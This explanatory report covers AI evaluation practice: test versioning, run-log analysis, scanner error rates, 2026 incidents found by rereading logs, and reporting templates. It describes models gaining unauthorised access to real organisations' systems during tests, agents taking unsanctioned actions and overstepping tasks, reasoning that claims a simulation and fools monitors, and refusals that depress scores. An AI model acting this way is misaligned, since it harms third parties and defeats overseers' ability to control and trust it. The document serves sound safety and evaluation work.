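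The effects also help readers judge whether the team stopped too early. If the last five rounds added nothing, the model may be close to its limit with these methods, but if the last round added seven points, another might have added more. In a test of hacking ability, a jump like that just before the final run should make readers suspect that the reported score is too low.

As with preregistration, the log guards against cherry-picking only if it is complete, so it has to include the settings the team tried and discarded. It also needs to distinguish runs discarded because the software crashed from runs discarded because the team disliked the result.

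### Versions and labels

Tests change too, as people fix bugs and add questions. The AAIMES Network recommends giving each version of a test a three-part number. The first part changes when the design changes significantly, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes.

The hospital's evaluators might call their original test version 1.0.0. Fixing the scoring program so that it accepts "0.5 g" for 500 mg would make it 1.0.1, adding 50 questions about children would make it 1.1.0, and requiring answers to also include the necessary warnings would make it 2.0.0. Under that new requirement, the assistant's score on the original 500 questions would fall from 96% to 89% even if its answers were the same. Without version numbers, a manager comparing the two reports might conclude that an update had made the assistant worse.

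The network also asks evaluators to save the *commit hash*, a code that identifies the exact version of the software used in a run. Each stored log should have a label showing whether it comes from debugging, development or the final test. Otherwise, a later reader may mistake a harmless trial for a real result, or treat a practice run with the safeguards deliberately turned off as evidence of how the product behaves.

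### Studies of people using AI

The hospital may care less about the assistant's score than about whether nurses make fewer mistakes when they use it. A *human uplift study* measures this by comparing people with and without access to an AI system. Researchers also use these studies to test whether AI makes dangerous tasks easier.

The AAIMES Network leaves uplift studies out of its guide. NIST released a separate draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these studies about the methodological problems they face. The solutions documented in the paper include standard task libraries and versioned software for running the study.

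Versioning is harder here because a study may take weeks, and a provider can update the model halfway through. The first nurses and the last would then have used different assistants. The record also has to describe the comparison group. If nurses in that group were free to use another chatbot on their phones, the assistant may seem to make little difference only because almost everyone had AI help. In a study of a dangerous task, leaving this out could make a serious risk look small. Evaluators should also record how much training participants had, since people new to the system may get much less out of it than they will after six months of practice.

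### What a small team can afford

A small evaluator may not be able to do all this. Running 500 questions five times with each of two prompts, the team's and the hospital's, would produce 5,000 answers instead of 500, and a pharmacist would have to mark at least a sample of them. If only large companies can meet the standard, there may be fewer independent tests, which would be worse for safety than having some tests with incomplete records.

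The AAIMES Network concedes that it is an open question which items evaluators with limited resources should prioritize. It also leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice. This gap is awkward because the guide is for third-party evaluators, who, as the network acknowledges, are often short of resources.

But most of the expense comes from the extra testing. Recording the model version, prompt and settings takes minutes, and free evaluation software such as Inspect or Moonshot can log much of the rest automatically. A small team could reasonably start with these records.

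It could then spend what money it has on testing the setting that differs most from real use. For the hospital, that is the system prompt, and 50 questions would be enough for a first look. At the rates in the example, the pharmacist would expect about 12 answers that give the right dose but omit a necessary warning under the hospital's prompt, and three or four under the evaluators' prompt. A difference that large is hard to miss, but 50 questions would be far too few to detect a rise in life-threatening answers from one in 1,000 to one in 200.

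## Run logs: what happened during the test

Suppose the hospital turns its assistant into an agent that can open patient records, search a drug database and draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign. To test it, evaluators ask for an antibiotic order for a patient, Mrs Ellis. In one run, the agent opens her record, sees that she is allergic to penicillin and drafts an order for a suitable alternative. In another, it opens the records of all 28 patients on the ward, drafts a penicillin order for the wrong patient, deletes it, then drafts the same correct order for Mrs Ellis. Both runs pass because the metric compares only the final draft with the answer key.

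The test set, metric and settings are also the same for both runs. Only from the run logs can a reader learn that in the second run the agent opened 27 records it had no reason to open and nearly prescribed for the wrong patient. Agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress, according to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems.)

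### What a log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, the system prompt, the tools and the stopping conditions. The benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold adds instructions, and the model's provider may add more, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received.

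During execution, the scaffold runs the model in a loop. For each step, the log shows the text the model wrote, often including its reasoning, any tool it called, and the result or error message returned. The loop may run for a few steps or thousands before the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

The outputs are the final submission and its grading. The log should include what the grader received, the rubric it applied and its decision, because a bad grader can mark a good run as a failure.

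### From a score to a decision

According to Kirgis and colleagues, a manager who puts an agent to work because of its score infers that the score reflects the agent's ability, that this ability carries over to real use, and that an able agent is also safe. Any of these inferences can be wrong without affecting the score.

A score can overstate an agent's ability, for instance if the agent finds the answers online, or understate it, for instance if the agent refuses the task. UK AISI examined 6,390 logs from nine models that had each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025. One model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts, and the pass rate counted these refusals as failures. The researchers noticed refusals while reading a sample of failed runs, and they found out how common these were by plotting the length of every log. About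 30% of this model's logs were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those logs were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". A government relying on the pass rate might have decided that the model couldn't do tasks it had never tried, which would be a dangerous mistake if someone later persuaded it to try.

Even when an agent really did the task in a test, its success may not show that it would be useful in practice. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which examined software repairs that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs, in many cases because the code was hard to read or ignored the project's standards.

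On safety, Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that had to follow a policy document, in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a policy violation. Failures also differ in how much harm they do. In tests of airline customer service, one agent charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000, using the wrong payment method, and another refunded $200 when it should have refunded $100. A pass/fail metric gives such a run zero, the same score it gives when an agent gives up and asks for human help. If two agents both scored 90%, an airline would much prefer the one whose failures were requests for help.

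### An airline test with 25 flawed tasks

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate log analysis on τ-bench Airline, a set of 50 customer service tasks from the company Sierra. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to talk to it, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow the airline's written policy. The researchers used runs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their metric, pass^5, is the chance that an agent completes a task correctly in all five attempts.

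The researchers first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. They used what they found to write a rubric for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges read logs of failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and decided whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

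Twenty-five of the 50 tasks had problems. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Some of the answer keys required a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent could pass those tasks only by breaking the rules. This is worse than ordinary noise because the benchmark rewarded behaviour that an airline would want to avoid.

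Average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, a difference of 19.2 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as performance "under-elicited by nearly 50%", meaning that the reported figure was 48% lower than the corrected one (20.8 / 40.0 = 52%).

The two averages also imply that agents almost always failed the flawed tasks. On average, an agent's score was equivalent to consistently passing 10.4 of the 50 tasks, including 10 of the 25 sound ones. That leaves 0.4 of the 25 flawed tasks, or 1.6%. Removing half the tasks will nearly double the average whenever agents almost always fail that half, even if those tasks are fair but very hard. How to interpret the increase therefore depends on whether the researchers were right that the tasks were flawed.

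Most of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues flagged probably were flawed. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, including 20 of the 25. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that check only after finishing their own analysis. The model judges were less reliable without human help. GPT-5 flagged 12 tasks that the researchers considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. The researchers dropped the flawed tasks instead of repairing them and rerunning the agents, so 40.0% is not an estimate of how the agents would do on 50 sound tasks.

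They also had a model judge use the logs to count how often each agent gave in when the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbids, which happens in 13 of the sound tasks. The benchmark doesn't score this separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The ratio is rough because it comes from only 13 tasks, but an airline would still want to know about it, because customers who learn that the agent gives in will push more often.

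### Test answers in the scaffold

The case of the overcharged customer comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. The team searched some of the logs with Docent, a program that uses a language model to find runs matching a written description.

One of the benchmarks was the same airline test. Its official code includes a scaffold that shows the agent worked examples before it starts. The log search revealed that the examples included actual test tasks, so the agents had been reading some of the answers. By then the team had spent $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, and had to exclude all of them from its benchmark results. Comparing the examples with the test set would have exposed the leak before the first run, but few people would think to look for a leak in a benchmark's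 official repository.

The overcharging happened in runs with the leaky scaffold. Those runs are still good evidence that agents make such mistakes, but an airline can't use them to estimate how often to expect them.

Kapoor and colleagues analysed 1,634 logs from three other benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent that was supposed to research a question on the web came across the benchmark's own answers, though it did not always use them. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle it had not caused, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the agent would have succeeded without the obstacle or just failed for another reason.

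Agents in one benchmark also received conflicting instructions for when they couldn't find the information. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained what they had been unable to find, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. This penalised agents for admitting what they didn't know, which a hospital would want them to do.

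To check the search, people read 31 to 49 flagged logs for each of three rubrics and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, so false alarms were evidently uncommon for these rubrics. They did not check unflagged logs, because it is much harder to confirm that a long log contains nothing of interest, so it is unclear how much the search missed.

### Seven steps, with refusals as the example

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for such searches. Its running example is a set of hacking challenges on which models did unexpectedly badly. Most of its authors work at UK AISI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also contributed, drawing on its experience of finding agents that cheated in its own tests, which it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

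1. **State the purpose.** The team wanted to know whether it could trust the scores.
2. **Organise the logs.** They put the logs in a database, removed incomplete runs and checked that every model had the same number of attempts. (Someone looking for harm should keep the incomplete runs, because the agent may have caused the crash.)
3. **Read some of them.** Dubois and colleagues recommend a mixture of passes and failures, long and short logs, and suspiciously quick successes. In low-scoring runs, the team saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found some refusals but missed others.
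4. **Narrow the question.** "Can we trust the scores?" became "are refusals causing the failures?", which a reader can answer from a log.
5. **Build a scanner.** A scanner is an automated check, either a search for fixed words or a language model with a rubric. Theirs sorted runs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It helps to make a scanner cite the passage it relies on, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the log.
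6. **Validate the scanner against human labels.** On 400 samples, the scanner chose the same category as a human 99% of the time. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents gave up and called the task unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner again.
7. **Use the results.** Evaluators can repair the test, rerun the affected tasks or analyse the labels statistically.

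In the sixth step, the people who label the logs should ideally not see the scanner's verdicts first, because they may just agree with them. They also have to label some logs that the scanner did not flag, to find out what it misses. Only one researcher labelled the refusals, which Dubois and colleagues justify by saying that refusals are fairly objective. They recommend several raters for questions such as "was this harmful?". The 99% is therefore encouraging for refusals, but a scanner may do much worse on subtler behaviour.

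### Ten harmful runs in 100,000

Suppose a developer has 100,000 logs, and in 10 of them the agent did something harmful. Its scanner catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, the result will be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | about 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | about 98,990 | about 98,990 |

More than 99% of the flags are false alarms, even though the scanner classifies about 99% of all the logs correctly. It wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless runs (1%) and correctly flags 9 or 10 of the 10 harmful ones (95%). If the developer reported the number of flags as the number of harmful runs, the figure would be about 100 times too high.

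The scanner still saves a lot of review time. If a person needs five minutes to check a log, checking the flagged logs would take about 84 hours. Checking all 100,000 would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

The developer could use a stricter scanner that wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless runs but catches only half of the harmful ones. It would flag about 15 logs, which someone could read in a morning. Five of them would show harmful runs, but the scanner would miss the other five. A false alarm takes five minutes to check, whereas a missed run might be one in which the agent deleted a patient's records, and the developer would go on believing that this never happens. Kirgis and colleagues likewise advise evaluators looking for rare incidents to focus on avoiding misses, since people can easily rule out the false alarms. If the aim is to estimate how common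 a behaviour is, or how it affects success, both kinds of error matter.

If its misses are independent, even the more sensitive scanner has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). So a developer that searches old evaluation logs for incidents, as several did in 2026, can't treat the confirmed cases as a complete list.

Confirming that a scanner catches 95% of cases is also hard. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that estimating this rate usefully takes about 100 confirmed cases. If one log in ten contains the problem, people have to read about 1,000 logs to find that many. If one in 10,000 does, as in this example, they would have to read a million, ten times as many as the developer has. Evaluators can make artificial cases instead, but real ones may be subtler.

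### How well scanners do in practice

The scanner in the example is better than most that Mohl and colleagues tested. They built scanners for four kinds of flaw in agent benchmarks: answers the agent could find, broken tools, answers that were easy to guess, and unclear answer formats. Judged against human labels, individual scanners caught between 17% and 93% of the problems and wrongly flagged between 3% and 16% of the sound runs. At the 16% rate, a search of 100,000 logs would produce about 16,000 false alarms.

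Using two models as scanners and accepting a flag from either helped in some cases. For unclear answer formats, one model caught 25% of the problems and the other 45%, while together they caught 61%. Together they also wrongly flagged 13% of the sound runs, compared with 3% and 11% separately. The higher error rate is acceptable when searching for rare harms, provided someone has time to read the extra flags.

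These figures are uncertain. The human graders could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them, and they sometimes reasonably disagreed. Mohl and colleagues also did little to tune the scanners, so better ones are surely possible, but even these found flaws that the reviewers would have struggled to find unaided.

How well a scanner works depends partly on what it can read, and its catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When the same model could check each step, it flagged every one of these faulty runs and none of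 100 correct ones.

The faults in Mohammadi's study were artificial and the support desk was simple. On harder material, judges can do badly even when they can see the agent's steps. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested judges on runs from a newer version of the airline benchmark, asking them to distinguish runs in which the agent wrongly reported success from real successes. No combination of judge and prompt achieved an AUC above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5.

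A scanner can also detect a problem that never gets reported. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic check that could block a release flagged none of them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about a suspected fault in 125. Most of the notes concerned the customer's basket or the step at which the customer confirms the order. The judge's form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so nearly all of these notes were filed under "brand voice", and the release check didn't use the judge's scores. This is one company's agent, but a hospital could lose a finding in the same way if its form had no category for "opened the wrong record".

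### Cost, privacy and a model's stated reasons

Better tests would reduce the need for logs only if someone already knew what to look for, and the same is true of better metrics. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee everything an agent will do over thousands of steps. Evaluators should still use what they find in the logs to repair the test, so that the next team doesn't have to rediscover the same 25 flawed airline tasks.

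Cost is a more serious objection. Mohl and colleagues report that a single agent task can use 100 million tokens or more. An evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from running extra tasks than from reading logs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading is cheaper than running, because a judge goes through the finished log only a few times, while an agent must process its growing history at every step. Some of them work for organisations that make log-reading software, so they have an interest in the answer, but the argument is plausible. Evaluators can also start with methods that cost almost nothing. UK AISI measured the extent of its refusal problem by counting messages. Its paper *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes its free program Inspect Scout, which can search thousands of logs in parallel.

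Logs can also contain personal information, trade secrets and test answers that would contaminate future models. These are good reasons not to publish every log, but an organisation can still keep and read its own. For outside review, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by testing its agent on invented patients.

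The hardest problem is that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice questions with hints towards an answer, then looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. The share of these cases in which the written reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An earlier study that Young cites found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint, but even the highest leaves many cases in which a reader would get the wrong explanation.

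Young also found, using a keyword search, that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so evaluators who save only the answers would lose most of these mentions. Written reasoning may be more faithful on long tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which it tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A model can pick option B because of a hint without writing about the hint, but it probably can't plan 30 steps of work without writing some of the plan down.

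Evaluators should take an admission in the reasoning seriously but give much less weight to the absence of one. The tool calls are better evidence, because the scaffold records them regardless of what the model writes. If the hospital's agent writes that it consulted only Mrs Ellis's record, the log will still list the other 27 records it opened.

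## Incidents found in 2026 by rereading evaluation logs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own stored logs for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three in which one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed any of them at the time, and neither had the first two affected organisations it managed to contact.

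The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called a flag. A metric that counts only retrieved flags does not record which other computers the model attacked. One run ended when its session timed out, so a table of scores would presumably have shown it as an ordinary failure.

The score therefore did not reflect a serious risk, but the logs preserved the evidence, so two premises of the argument for keeping records held. The other two, that someone examines the records and does so in time to change a decision, held only partly.

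### From 141,006 logs to 481 million

Anthropic searched its logs several times between July and September.

| Search | Logs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | A set of logs that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run from January |
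| Wider search, first stage | About 481 million logs | 9.2 million with signs of internet access |
| Wider search, second stage | Those 9.2 million | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

In July, Anthropic left the search to an AI agent because it had a great many logs and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In its 9 September follow-up, Anthropic explained that the search had missed a set of logs, including the January log, from tests that also turned out to have internet access.

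The missing logs turned up in August, when Anthropic was assembling material for METR, the non-profit evaluator that was going to review the incidents. Anthropic scanned them and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also gained access to real systems. This was the oldest incident, but it was discovered last, more than six months after it happened. Anthropic found it before METR had found anything, because it had to prepare the material for an outside reader. Someone filling in a datasheet may likewise notice a problem before anybody reads the answers.

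METR's investigation covers all four incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. It is separate from METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based only on the risk report, so it is not an independent check of the logs.

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened the search to include training environments, the logs of helper agents, and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged about 1.9% of the logs, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes a log, a person would have needed about 380 years of full-time work.

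The wider search also depended less on anyone knowing how the tests had been set up, because it looked for traces of internet use in the logs themselves. The July search had covered tests in which Anthropic believed that a model could have reached the internet, and Anthropic's beliefs about internet access had been wrong.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Known cases may also be easier to find than unknown ones, especially if the search's designers have them in mind. Anthropic's result makes many similar incidents unlikely, but it can't rule out a fifth incident.

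### A false description of the test

In all four incidents, the prompt incorrectly stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Neither company knew this until the July search.

The false statement was part of the measurement record, so anyone who used the prompts to decide which logs to check would have skipped these runs. Repeating the test from its written description might not have exposed the problem either, because a team following it literally would have built an environment without internet access.

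The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose the evaluators write that their agent works on a copy of the patient database, when it is connected to the live one. Every log will contain the same mistake, however carefully they save each run. A better entry would also include the evidence: "We changed a test patient's address through the agent on 3 March and confirmed that the live record stayed the same." Readers could then tell whether the team had checked the claim or only assumed it.

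In its July report, Anthropic listed several measures that could have prevented the incidents or helped to surface the problem sooner:

- checking every possible route to the internet before the tests began;
- monitoring the evaluation logs in real time;
- reviewing the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which both Anthropic and Irregular could have done.

It added that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had said they did have internet access. The prompts also did not limit where a model could look for the flag.

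Only the last item on the list requires rereading old records. The first might have taken the least effort, because it would have caught the error before there were any logs to search. But like a better metric, it protects only against dangers someone has thought of.

Anthropic now asks outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), partners should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the environment and makes the claim false. It also gives anyone who later reads the logs a rule to check the model's actions against.

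### Why the logs lay unread

Anthropic found the first three incidents within about a day of starting to look, so the difficulty of reading the logs doesn't explain why the April case went unnoticed for three months.

Anthropic explains that its efforts to improve monitoring had not covered evaluations, especially those built by outside companies. It had monitored some high-risk tests, sometimes in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the logs afterwards.

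Sampling is a reasonable way to learn about common behaviour but a poor way to find rare incidents. The July search found six relevant runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, put the criticism more strongly in a letter to Anthropic on 2 September. He wrote that nothing in the company's answers to his earlier questions suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones, and a week after the letter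 Anthropic disclosed the fourth.

Anthropic describes the July search as proactive and points out that the affected organisations had not detected the activity. The description is fair in that no victim had complained, but Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, notes that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did.

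An internal team at OpenAI observed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, according to a company report cited in Casar's letter. The team did not escalate it, and OpenAI disclosed the incident about two months later. Whoever reviews the records therefore also has to recognise what matters and know whom to tell. Anthropic described a related problem with its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

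The findings still came in time to change some decisions. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The organisations could then investigate and repair any damage. But Anthropic regularly runs these tests before releasing a model, and by July it had already released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, two of the models involved. Nobody had read the logs before those releases, so Anthropic could not use them in its release decisions.

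### A second reading of the same logs

The relevant logs still needed interpretation once they were found. In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably the models act as intended). It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation.

By September it had changed its mind, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly.

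Anthropic took the results of the model's actions from the log of the Mythos 5 incident, removed the model's comments on them, and showed them one at a time, without the earlier context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic could make this comparison because the log contained the results of the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

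Anthropic also restarted the model from chosen points in the log with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but didn't significantly change its actions. The model mostly stopped when it was told explicitly that it had reached a live system on the public internet. Anthropic cautions that these reruns can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

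Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. A reviewer who accepts such a claim may also dismiss the log of a real incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

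### An alarm at the UK AI Security Institute

Järviniemi and colleagues were investigating a different incident, in UK AISI's own tests, where the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. On 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test system in an unexpected way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge and found that in ten of them an agent had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. It published a report on 4 August.

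The logs let the institute count 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A network alarm alone would not have shown how many actions each model took, or that more than one developer's models were involved. The institute has not found evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

It then scanned about 40,000 transcripts from older tests, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It is also building real-time monitoring into future tests. Unlike a stored log, this monitoring can stop a run before it does more damage.

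### A setting that switched off the logging

The logs contained evidence of the July incidents, but nobody had looked at it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a gap in the records themselves, involving the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not work on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

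The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes the incident to a setting meant only for internal use. The setting had switched off both the blocking of harmful exchanges and the logging of flagged ones, so the people who would normally review the flags had none to review. An empty list of flags could mean that nobody had asked for anything dangerous or that logging was off. To tell which, a reviewer needs a separate record of when the filters and the logging were on.

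The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

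This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the 378. Even if none of the 30 was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 transcripts could plausibly be concerning. No human read most of the other transcripts, so the conclusion about them depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous requests.

The gap also affected Anthropic's February risk report, which had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February assessment from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

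### Milder cases in October

On 9 October Anthropic published another set of cases, this time from both evaluations and its own internal use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. It left out the names of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

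Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact. They may also be harder to recognise in a log. Any public network address is suspicious in a test that is supposed to be sealed off. But an agent that is allowed to use the web may submit many forms, and a reviewer can identify an unauthorised submission only if the record also states what the agent was allowed to submit.

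The October cases are consistent with the search of 481 million logs, which found no further incidents "of similar or worse severity". But a manager who remembered only that Anthropic had found "no other cases" would have underestimated how often its models did things they shouldn't.

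## Published evaluation reports: templates, gaps and reasons to withhold

Few people outside Anthropic could have found its 2026 incidents, because few had its run logs. Customers, researchers and the public usually have only the evaluation report, and whoever writes it chooses what to include. A template limits that choice by giving every author the same questions to answer, so readers can see which answers are missing.

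Model cards have room for test results but require little detail about how someone obtained them. Researchers have since proposed at least six templates that cover evaluation in more detail. The first was BenchmarkCards, in 2024. Four followed in 2025: *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), *Eval Factsheets* from Meta (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), and STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The sixth, *Evaluation Cards*, dates from June 2026 and is also a working website. Despite their similar names, the templates describe different things.

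| Template | What one document describes | Who would mainly use it |
|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | One benchmark: what it measures, how it calculates a score, its limitations | People choosing a benchmark or interpreting a score on it |
| Eval Factsheets | One evaluation method, in 27 questions | Researchers, and people choosing or approving a model |
| EvalCards | One model's results on many benchmarks | People comparing models for a job |
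| Audit Cards | The circumstances of one audit: who ran it, with what access, and who paid | Policymakers and others who rely on audits |
| STREAM | The chemical and biological tests in a developer's model report | Readers judging a developer's claims about these dangers |
| Evaluation Cards | Published scores, with details of the model, the benchmark and the test run | Researchers, and policymakers with little time |

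A risk can therefore be visible in one template and invisible in another. The next table gives some examples, using the hospital assistant.

| Field | Template with it | Template without it | What the answer might tell the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages tested | EvalCards | Audit Cards | The assistant "supports" 30 languages, and the developer tested one |
| Selection and pay of the evaluators | Audit Cards | EvalCards | The developer picked the testing company and can drop it next year |
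| When the results expire | Audit Cards | EvalCards | The developer has retrained the model since the test |
| Purpose of the test | Eval Factsheets | EvalCards | Engineers built it for quick comparisons between drafts, so it has no rare emergencies |
| Contamination | Eval Factsheets | Evaluation Cards | The assistant may have seen the questions before |
| Prompting behind each score | EvalCards | BenchmarkCards | The assistant saw worked examples first, which nurses won't give it |

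Some of these gaps follow from what a template documents. BenchmarkCards don't contain models' scores, so they can't include the prompt behind a score. Other gaps are design choices. In Evaluation Cards, an author can mention contamination in a free-text field about limitations, but doing so doesn't affect the measure of completeness. The project plans to add a separate field for contamination.

One of the most useful fields, "gaming risk", comes from a template with a narrower purpose. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) covers metrics that rate explanations of a model's decisions. In this field, authors describe how a method could get a high score without improving what the metric is supposed to measure. In the worked example, the metric hides the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important, then checks whether the model becomes less confident.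 A poor explanation can score well by marking parts whose removal makes the image look so unnatural that the model's confidence drops.

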